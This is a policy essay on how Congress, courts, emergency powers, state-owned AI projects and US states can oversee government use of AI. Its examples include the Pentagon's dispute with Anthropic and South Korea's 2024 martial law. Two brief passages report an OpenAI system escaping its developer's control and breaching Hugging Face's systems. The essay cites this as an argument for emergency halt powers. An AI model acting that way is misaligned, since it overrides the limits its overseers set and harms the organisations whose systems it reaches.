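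Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven after thousands of employees protested. Other companies took over the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions before its talks with the Pentagon failed. The Pentagon's technology chief said in September 2026 that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Claude, so replacing Anthropic for most of that work took roughly seven months.

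Anthropic's refusal still had some effect. It made a private negotiation public, and OpenAI had to defend its own terms and then tighten them. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic. Refusals also delay governments, which could matter if a government needed a capability quickly, for example to suppress protests before a court could act. But that delay will shrink as models become easier to swap, and it disappears if an agency can use a model that anyone may download, such as Llama.

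A statute would avoid the problem of competition between suppliers, because it would bind the agency whichever company it bought from. The Senate's draft of the 2027 defence bill would set such a rule for human supervision of autonomous weapons.

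## Legislatures' capacity to oversee government AI

The Senate's proposed rule on autonomous weapons, like any statute on government AI, will work only if legislators can find out whether agencies obey it. Most legislators are generalists, while the agencies employ people who understand the systems. Representative Chuck Mosher described the same problem in 1972, telling the House that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

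### The tools and the knowledge they need

| Tool | What it does | Technical knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Officials or company executives answer legislators' questions | Enough to notice an evasive answer |
| Subpoena | Orders someone to testify or hand over documents | Which records exist, such as test results and logs |
| Reporting duty | Makes an agency report on a subject, often every year | How to define the subject so that the agency can't leave out awkward cases |
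| Audit | Outside staff examine an agency's records and systems | The most, because auditors may have to test the software |
| Control of money | Funds a programme, cuts it or attaches conditions | Which part of the budget pays for the system |

If an immigration agency uses a model to choose whom to investigate, the agency's head might say at a hearing that an officer reviews every case. A well-briefed legislator would ask how long each review takes and how often officers overrule the model. The agency's logs may contain the answer, but the committee will get the logs by subpoena only if its staff know to ask for them.

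Definitions matter most for reporting duties. The FBI's Section 702 figures, for example, left out searches that agents made through a filter.

In Congress, a committee's chair comes from the majority party, sets the agenda, and usually holds the subpoena power. On the House Oversight and Judiciary committees, the chair need only consult the senior minority member before issuing a subpoena, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). If an official defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to hold them in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

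### The Office of Technology Assessment

For more than two decades Congress had its own agency for technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress created it in 1972, and one historian of the office sees its creation as part of a wider effort to regain authority from President Nixon. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, sat on its board. A committee chair could request a study, including on behalf of minority members. Executive agencies had to supply the information that OTA asked for, and the board could issue subpoenas by majority vote. OTA's reports set out the options without recommending one.

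The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995, and it had 143 full-time staff when it closed that September (Office of Technology Assessment, 1996). It also relied heavily on contractors.

Critics said that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was slow, biased and unnecessary. A thorough report could take 18 months or more, and Congress sometimes decided the matter before it was finished. The accusation of bias came mainly from Republicans, who objected to OTA's sceptical reports on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, replied that OTA was sceptical because it thought the technology wouldn't work as claimed. The new Republican majority of 1995 had promised to cut Congress's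 own staff. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill that ended OTA's funding, conceded that the office had done a good job but argued that other agencies could do the same work. A proposal to move most of OTA's analysts and money to the Congressional Research Service failed.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has taken over part of the role of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 2002 it tried out technology assessment with a $500,000 study of fingerprint and face recognition at the border, including the effects on privacy. By 2019 it had completed 16 assessments. That year it set up a science and technology team with 49 analysts and announced plans to expand it to 140, about the size of OTA's permanent staff. GAO as a whole had 3,250 employees in 2019, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

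The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has some advantages over the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for overseeing government AI. As an auditor, it can examine what an agency did with a technology, whereas OTA mostly studied what a technology might do. But as of 2020, GAO's technology assessments were based on instructions in committee reports rather than a statute, and no board drawn equally from both parties governs them. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending law left it out.

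### A reporting duty at the Pentagon

Congress also depends on experts inside the executive branch, and an administration can cut their staff or stop publishing their work. In 1983, after rifles had jammed in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests, Congress created an office to check whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Its head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. If the director's annual report is secret or restricted, the law requires the director to give Congress an unrestricted version at the same time. The Senate's draft defense bill would have the office check autonomous weapons too.

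In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). He projected savings of $300 million a year. The office closed two divisions, one of which had handled emerging technologies. Staffing had recovered to 45 by September 2025.

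GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office went from overseeing 265 programmes to 173 in a year. The cuts do not explain the whole fall, because some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled others. But the remaining staff told GAO that they were covering more programmes, some in fields they did not know. GAO concluded that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, though it did not identify a case of this.

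The statement accompanying Congress's 2026 spending law gave the office 60 days to report on the effects of the cuts, but by May 2026 it had not done so. By the end of July the office had removed all its annual reports from its public website, and readers now need a Pentagon access card to see them. A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

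The official's worry is reasonable, because AI makes it easier to combine scattered facts. But the reports were written for publication, and anyone could have copied them during the years they were online. Removing them now probably inconveniences American voters and journalists more than foreign intelligence services.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, sent Hegseth a letter with 26 questions about the cuts and the missing reports (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They set a deadline of August 26, but as members of the minority they could not compel him to answer.

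Congress also used its control of money, giving the testing account $336 million for 2026, about $18 million more than the White House had requested, according to ArcaMax. The 2026 defence act requires the secretary to request enough for the office to do its legal duties. In April the administration nevertheless requested $112.4 million for 2027, a cut of two-thirds, as the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) shows. Congress can refuse the cut, but it has no simple way to make a secretary hire good testers with the money.

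Other parts of the Pentagon have withheld information. GAO found that at least three of 28 defence organisations facing workforce cuts had not given Congress the required explanation, according to Defense One (2026). One of the three audits defence contractors. Some legislators want penalties for such failures. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's draft defence bill would restrict officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. The penalty is minor, but Congress can apply it without cutting a programme that troops need.

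### What the new majority plans

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets on January 3. They have promised to investigate AI companies, chip exports and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey joked about the large number of subpoenas they would issue.

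In November, Representative Delia Ramirez and 26 other House Democrats sought information about the Department of Homeland Security by writing to 12 of its technology suppliers, including Palantir and Clearview AI. Their requests cover contracts since January 2025, data-handling policies, and nondisclosure agreements (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Companies may be easier to question than the department because they have less ground to claim that their records are privileged.

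The administration has already signalled that it will resist oversight. On November 9 the White House counsel warned Robert Garcia, who expects to chair the House Oversight Committee, that his investigations could amount to "blatant criminality".

Democrats disagree about which committee should handle AI. Senator Ben Ray Luján asked in September for a bipartisan select committee to hold hearings and coordinate work now spread across the Senate. He argued that AI is advancing faster than existing committees can evaluate it and "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator John Hickenlooper made a similar proposal after the election. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee. Ted Cruz, the Republican who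 chairs the Commerce Committee, said taking AI away from committees like his "makes no sense".

Several incoming Democratic chairs have the same reason to object. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select committee to protect their jurisdictions. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule one out. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer defeated Van Hollen for the Democratic leadership on December 1 and has not stated a position.

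The House already has a less formal group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran launched on November 19. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). After an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to bring together developers, officials and independent experts to brief Congress on the causes. A caucus is a voluntary association of members and cannot issue subpoenas, so it will learn only what those people choose to share.

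### Is expertise the bottleneck?

House Speaker Mike Johnson has argued for leaving much of the rule-making on AI to industry because "Congress is obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people developing the technology, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. Few legislators could design a reactor or an airliner either, so Congress created expert agencies to regulate them. Representative Ro Khanna has proposed a similar agency for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

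Much of the recent record suggests that Congress's main problem was political. Ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to act on AI oversight before the midterms, citing dozens of existing bipartisan bills. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that Johnson instead cancelled a day of votes, starting the pre-election recess early. He had also refused to reconvene a bipartisan AI task force, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*.

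Democrats then set up their own commission on AI, which critics consider too close to the industry. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* cites campaign records showing that AI investors, executives and political funds gave the commission's members unusually large support. One such fund, Leading the Future, spent more than $8 million opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. Donations do not prove that a member changed position, since companies also fund politicians who already agree with them. But spending that much against one candidate gives others a reason to be cautious.

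The testing office is an even clearer case, because Congress had expertise there. GAO explained what had gone wrong, and Warren and Norcross asked detailed questions, but the two legislators had no way to make the Pentagon answer. Secrecy can also keep Congress from getting answers, as Senator Wyden found with the surveillance court's ruling on those filters. OTA's history suggests that good analysis does not protect the agency that produces it, since its reports on missile defence antagonized members of the party that later abolished it.

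Party loyalty does not explain everything, however. A Republican Congress gave the testing office more money than a Republican president requested, and a Republican-controlled Senate committee ordered the GAO review. Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, although its target was a company rather than the administration.

Expertise matters most when legislators do not yet know there is a problem. Outsiders could not easily have asked about the FBI's filters without knowing how its search software worked. Such ignorance may become more common. Nat Purser, whose group supports compulsory audits of AI developers, said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

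The next Congress will provide a rough test of what has kept legislators from learning how agencies use AI. In January the majority's incentive to investigate the president's agencies will change, while its staff will know about as much as they do now. If committees then learn this quickly, partisanship was probably the main obstacle. If they issue many subpoenas and still learn little, lack of expertise and executive secrecy will be better explanations.

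### Could legislators use AI themselves?

AI could help small committee staffs by comparing thousands of pages of contracts with test results, finding contradictions in officials' testimony and suggesting which records to request. In explaining why it withdrew its testing reports, the Pentagon assumed that AI can extract a detailed picture of military weaknesses from unclassified documents. If so, congressional staff could use AI to find the same weaknesses and ask what the Pentagon is doing about them. AI could also have shortened the research for OTA's 18-month studies, although outside experts would still have needed time to review the drafts.

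AI might not narrow the gap between legislatures and the agencies they oversee, because agencies can use the same models and also have the underlying data. An agency could answer a subpoena with a huge volume of AI-written material and leave the committee to find what matters. A committee that relied on a commercial model would also depend on a company it may be investigating. At a House roundtable in April, Representative James Walkinshaw worried that federal workers were giving sensitive government data to chatbots, according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Committee staff who put subpoenaed records into a chatbot would run the same risk. For classified programmes, they would need a model approved for secure systems, and the executive branch controls most of those.

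## Emergency powers and state-run AI projects

Hearings and audits take months, and in a crisis a government may have to act before the legislature can meet. Emergency powers let a president or cabinet immediately do things that would normally require a new law. A government could use these powers to take control of AI companies or their computers. It could also build its own AI systems, and the legislature would then have to oversee a state project, as the US Congress had to do with nuclear weapons.

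### How emergencies start and why they rarely end

In the United States, most emergency powers operate through the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A president declares an emergency, which the Act does not define, and names the statutes he intends to use. Each contains a power that Congress approved in advance. The Brennan Center has counted 148 of these powers, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Senate Report 118-316* (2024). They include control of domestic transport and communications channels. Nearly 70% of them have never been used.

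A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice to renew it. Because renewal is easy, emergencies accumulate. In 2024, 43 were in force, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. All but three supported economic sanctions, which most legislators accept, so Congress had little reason to look closely at them.

Congress could originally end an emergency on its own. The Niskanen Center's *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system* explains that any member could bring a concurrent resolution to the floor. The resolution needed a majority in each chamber, and the president could not veto it. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled out this kind of check in *INS v. Chadha*. An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, remain in the country, but the House voted to deport him under a law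 that allowed either chamber to overrule such decisions. The Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president, who may veto it.

In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act so that it can end an emergency only by joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall after Congress refused him the money, but he vetoed the resolution. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution. The Act also provides for a vote every six months, which both chambers treat as optional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2023).

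Expiry dates fail for political reasons too. A legislator who votes to end an emergency will get the blame if an attack follows, while few voters notice another extension. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and within weeks police had used it to put climate activists under house arrest. Parliament extended it six times. When it ended after two years, a new law had made several of its powers permanent.

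One remedy is to end an emergency automatically unless the legislature approves it. A US Senate committee backed a bill in 2024 that would have given Congress 30 days to approve a declaration, with each approval lasting up to a year, but the bill did not become law. Britain already has a similar rule for emergency regulations, which lapse unless both houses of Parliament approve them within seven days. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

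### The tariff ruling

Courts can limit an emergency power even when Congress lacks the votes to do so. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" imports, among other things. In 2025 President Trump used it to put tariffs on goods from almost every country. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by 6 votes to 3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the statute does not authorise tariffs. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and that the government could not name any statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax.

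Chief Justice John Roberts went further in a part of his opinion that only two colleagues joined, writing that judges should demand clear wording before concluding that Congress gave away so large a power. He saw no exception for emergency statutes, because emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that tariffs are a normal way to regulate imports and that Congress often gives presidents wide discretion in foreign affairs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026).

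The Court decided only what a president may do under IEEPA once he has declared an emergency. It did not decide whether decades-old trade deficits were an emergency, and the government maintained that no court could. The ruling came a year after the first tariffs. By then the government had collected about $166 billion that it had to start refunding, according to The National Law Review's *US Tariff Update* (2026).

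Within days Trump imposed a 10% global tariff under a 1974 law that allows such tariffs for at most 150 days to deal with "balance-of-payments deficits". The government's own lawyers had told an appeals court that this law had no obvious application to trade deficits. In May the US trade court ruled the new tariff unlawful by 2 votes to 1, but the ruling protected only two companies and the state of Washington. The tariff expired on schedule on July 24. At the same minute, tariffs of 10% and 12.5% took effect under a third law on goods from 60 trading partners, which supply more than 99% of US imports, according to WKYU's *A defiant Trump imposes replacement tariffs on biggest U.S. trading partners* (2026). The third law required an investigation first, but an expiry date does little to limit a president's power if another statute allows much the same thing.

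### Martial law in South Korea

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024 during a dispute with the opposition-controlled National Assembly over the budget and the impeachment of officials. The constitution allows martial law in a war or a comparable emergency. It also requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it.

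| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:27, December 3 | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 23:00 | A military decree bans political activity, including the Assembly's, and puts the media under military control |
| About 23:50 | Helicopters begin landing special forces at the Assembly, while members climb the fence to get past police |
| About 00:30, December 4 | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building, where staff have blocked the corridors with furniture |
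| About 01:00 | All 190 members present vote to end martial law |
| 04:30 | Martial law ends, after Yoon gives way |

The Assembly's vote could have legal force only if members managed to hold it, and they managed partly because some officers were slow to carry out their orders. The colonel who controlled flights over central Seoul testified that he held up the helicopters because nobody would tell him their mission. The delay of about 40 minutes may have decided the outcome, since soldiers entered the building only half an hour before the vote. Another colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, testified that his commander told him to bring the lawmakers out. Cho said he ordered reinforcements to stop before they reached a bridge on the way to the Assembly.

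Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, said Yoon phoned and told him to have troops break down the doors and drag the members out. Yoon denies this. The troops never entered the chamber. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that the military counterintelligence commander asked him to help locate politicians on an arrest list, and that he did not help.

When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office by 8 votes to 0 in April 2025, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and the passive way soldiers and police did their jobs. The crowds around the building, the poor plan, and a constitution that gave the Assembly a simple way to end the emergency also contributed. Many officers still obeyed orders, including the police who closed the gates and the crews who landed the helicopters.

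AI could have removed several of these delays. Software that approves military flights would not hold one back for lack of an explanation unless someone had designed it to. A system with access to phone locations could have found the politicians on the list without Hong's help, perhaps before they reached the Assembly. Armed robots at the fence would have carried out their orders in full, though developers could also build robots that refuse to block a legislature.

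In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced former South Korean President Yoon to life in prison for an illegal attempt to seize the Assembly, arrest politicians and establish unchecked power, according to the Associated Press' *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026). Yoon says he only meant to warn the opposition about its abuse of legislative power. Prosecutors are again seeking the death penalty, and the appeals court will rule on January 26, 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). In a separate case, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in July 2026 because Yoon had denied cabinet members their right to deliberate before the declaration and falsified the official proclamation to hide it, according to ICTJ's *South Korea's Supreme Court Upholds Prison Sentence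 for Yoon* (2026).

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted* (2026) reports that prosecutors have indicted 75 people in all. Five senior commanders received sentences of nine to 18 years in September, and the former national police chief received 12. The next officer who gets such an order will know about these sentences. In November the Supreme Court held that no national emergency had existed and that the declaration was "inherently unconstitutional and unlawful". American judges have been much less willing to rule on whether an emergency is real.

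### Emergency powers over AI companies

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed for the Korean War, comes closest among US statutes to an emergency power over AI. Without declaring a national emergency, the president can use it to make companies accept defence contracts and fill them ahead of other orders, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. The government used the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production of vaccines and ventilators, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on it to make developers report on the training and testing of their largest models.

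The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953, so a president can't use the Act to confiscate a data centre today. An order that gave the Pentagon priority access to a cloud company's chips might have nearly the same effect. Another law lets the president take over plants that refuse military orders when war is under way or imminent, but it is unclear whether a data centre would count as a plant. A president who seized a data centre without statutory authority would face the precedent of the 1952 steel case.

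Using the Defense Production Act to compel a company to supply a model, as the Pentagon threatened to do to Anthropic, raises harder questions. A senior defence official told Axios that the idea was to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the legality depends on what the government demands. Priority access to the existing Claude would be the easiest demand to defend, because the Act exists to put the government's orders ahead of other customers'.

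It is more doubtful that such an order could remove the contract's limits on use. The Commerce Department's rules for these orders let a company reject one if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its limits were terms of sale, and that a Claude retrained without safeguards was a product it had never sold. The government could have replied that it had already bought Claude, and that a supplier's standard terms should not override a defence statute. A retraining order might also violate the First Amendment if judges regard a developer's choices about what its model will say as speech.

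No court has decided these questions, because Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk instead of carrying out the threat. The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) call the threat probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. That is a strong claim about a power nobody used, but the threat did put pressure on Anthropic without a vote in Congress or a judge's approval.

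American law gives the president no clear power to halt a company's domestic AI work. IEEPA might provide some of that power, since it covers property in which foreigners have an interest, and the tariff ruling left intact the president's powers to "block" and "prohibit" transactions. A president could probably use it to stop a company from serving foreign customers, and might try to restrict its domestic business on the grounds that it has foreign investors. The European Commission has more direct power. Since August 2026, it has been able to require a developer under the AI Act to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market.

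Some advocates want an emergency power written specifically for AI. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that has since closed, published a model bill that would have let a new federal agency halt dangerous AI work. The argument for speed is that an AI system that escapes its developer's control, as OpenAI's did when it reached Hugging Face's systems, could do serious damage within hours. Judges can issue orders that quickly, but they need a law to apply. Without such a law, officials will be tempted to stretch a statute from 1950. In commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, Rozenshtein says the threat against Anthropic strengthens the case for Congress itself to set the rules for military AI.

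The argument for limits is that an official who can shut down a company can extract favours from it without ever using that power. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether an AI emergency was real, because much of the evidence would be classified or held by the company. A power to stop a system is less dangerous than a power to take it over, since a halt gives the government no new capability, but the government could still abuse it by halting every developer except a favoured one. The government could deal with urgent cases at a lower risk if halts also applied to its own systems and expired after a few days unless a judge extended them.

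### Government-owned AI

A government that owns its AI models and data centres has less need to compel others to provide them. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. The Pentagon sought the money through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Pentagon officials argue that this gives them flexibility for large one-time investments.

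The procedure also weakens Congress's control of the project. Legislators write regular spending bills every year and can attach conditions to them, whereas Senate rules keep most policy provisions out of a reconciliation bill. Those rules would probably exclude a ban on using the new data centres to monitor Americans, for example. The Republican-majority House Appropriations Committee called the Pentagon's approach "risky and uncoordinated". Its Senate counterpart, which also had a Republican majority, moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's reconciliation request into the regular defence spending bill.

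The Genesis Mission is a civilian government AI project that Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data with AI systems. The order compares it to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The project depends on private suppliers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The order requires the energy secretary to report on it to the president every year, but requires no report to Congress.

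In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted earlier that year that the government would eventually run such a project. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international version, in which only a consortium of states could build the most advanced AI. Their plan resembles a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected that proposal, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was in place.

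### How Congress oversaw the atom

The Manhattan Project had almost no outside oversight. It cost about $2 billion, which Congress approved largely without knowing what the money was for. Army and government leaders briefed a handful of senior legislators in 1944. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wasteful war spending, asked about one of the plants but dropped the matter at the secretary of war's request. He learned what the project was for only after he became president in April 1945.

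The Manhattan Project's workforce was not much of a check on the government. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know they were working on a bomb. Even without AI, a government can get around people's reluctance by keeping them ignorant. Among those who did know, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left when it became clear that Germany was not building a bomb. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition urging Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but it never reached him.

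After the war Congress built stronger institutions. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the atomic programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members needed Senate confirmation. The commission owned all the country's nuclear material and the plants that made it. Congress also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with nine members from each chamber, no more than five of whom could belong to the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Unlike other joint committees, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills to both chambers.

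The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had better access to secret work than Congress usually gets, and it developed expertise. But it became an advocate for the programme it oversaw. Its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and the committee later championed nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, because it promoted nuclear energy and regulated its safety. It assured people living near the Nevada test site that fallout posed little danger, but in 1990 Congress agreed to compensate many who had fallen ill. Congress split the commission into separate bodies for research and safety in 1974, and abolished the joint committee three years later.

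A similar committee for AI would know more than today's committees, and the select committee that some senators want could become one. Its members would need to see their job as something other than winning a race with China. Congress would also have to keep the office that builds the systems separate from the one that judges their safety.

### Nationalisation compared with private control

If a government took over the leading AI projects, the officials who command the army and police would also control the most capable AI. Private executives command no soldiers and face competitors, but they are unelected. Public ownership also has advantages. The U.S. Constitution limits what the government may do to people's speech and privacy, but mostly does not bind companies. A public project would have inspectors general and a budget that Congress must approve, and it could better protect its models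 from foreign spies. A single project might also face less pressure to cut corners on safety.

Many of these safeguards depend on overseers who can see the work and whom the president cannot easily dismiss. A national AI project would be highly classified, and Trump has already removed many of the inspectors general. Private ownership offers some protection that does not depend on overseers. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms publicly, sue, and keep selling to other customers. The head of a government laboratory who refused could expect to be replaced within days. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance, partly because of that advice. He lost access to nearly all nuclear weapons work because the government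 ran the only programme.

The number of independent AI projects may matter more for the distribution of power than who owns them. A public data centre that several laboratories and universities can use adds a competitor to the private ones. A national project that absorbs the leading companies leaves no competitors, and a private monopoly would be nearly as bad. An international consortium would spread control among states, but it would have no rivals by design, so citizens would have to rely on its member governments to restrain one another.

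The timing of the founding law also matters. Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act a year after the United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima. The Genesis Mission likewise began by executive order, and the Pentagon asked for its $46 billion before Congress had passed any law on how the military may use government-owned AI at home.

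## States and regions as a check on central power

If the federal government owned the most capable AI in the country, states and cities would still employ most of the police and keep many of the records on residents. State leaders answer to their own voters, and a president can't dismiss them. States can pass their own laws, refuse to lend officers to federal agencies, withhold data and sue. Their police can also investigate federal officers, though the federal government may hold the evidence. After an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, the FBI shut Minnesota's investigators out of the case.

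### The rule against commandeering

The US Supreme Court does not let Congress "commandeer" the states, which means ordering them to pass laws or ordering their officers to carry out federal ones. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it struck down a federal requirement that local police chiefs check the backgrounds of gun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), which concerned sports betting in New Jersey, it held that Congress also cannot forbid states to pass a law. The Court derives the rule from the Constitution, so Congress cannot repeal it. The rule does not protect local governments from their own state, however. For example, a 2025 Texas law requires most sheriffs to sign cooperation agreements with ICE.

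Congress can still pay states to cooperate. In 1987 the Court let it withhold 5% of certain highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 the Court held that Congress had gone too far by threatening to take all of a state's funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, unless the state expanded the programme. That money made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget. The Court has never said exactly where pressure becomes coercion. Agencies also need Congress's authority for the conditions they set. In June 2025 a federal judge stopped the Transportation Department from requiring states that receive grants to help with immigration arrests, because Congress had not approved that condition.

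A state can hinder federal enforcement by refusing to help, mainly because federal agencies are short of staff. ICE needs local officers to tell it who is in jail and where people live. If AI lets a small federal team find people without that help, a state's refusal will slow the team down less.

### The contest over state AI laws

The rule against commandeering offers states little protection from preemption. Congress may regulate AI companies and displace state rules for them, as long as the federal law gives rights or duties to the companies rather than orders to state legislatures.

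In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). That November, according to the Center for American Progress, House Republican leaders considered attaching a ban to the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed.

President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. A president cannot cancel state laws by decree, so the order relied on indirect pressure. It directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws, threatened to withhold some of those states' federal broadband money, and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* dates the task force to January 9, 2026.

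The first target was Colorado's 2024 law banning "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that might lead to decisions against people because of race, sex or similar traits. Elon Musk's xAI sued on April 9, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. A senior official said the law would force companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado agreed to pause enforcement the day the department joined, and a court order followed. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) counts this as the task force's first win. But no judge had ruled on whether the law was valid when Colorado agreed to the pause, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's announcement did not mention the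 task force.

Colorado has since replaced the law with a narrower one. State politicians had already delayed the original and discussed rewriting it, so the lawsuit may only have sped up the change. In July, a federal proposal against "ideological" state AI laws still singled out the repealed version, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on tools that make nude images of real people. The New Republic's *Trump's DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right* reports that the department called the ban broader than federal law. In October the attorney general merged the task force into a new one that mostly coordinates cases against criminals and foreign states that misuse AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* says the new task force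 took over the old one's open matters and staff.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models. They then split the draft into separate bills. In July, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, the bill with safety rules for the largest developers.

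Section 9 of the bill, published as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- what they disclose about catastrophic risks;
- outside audits of how they manage those risks;
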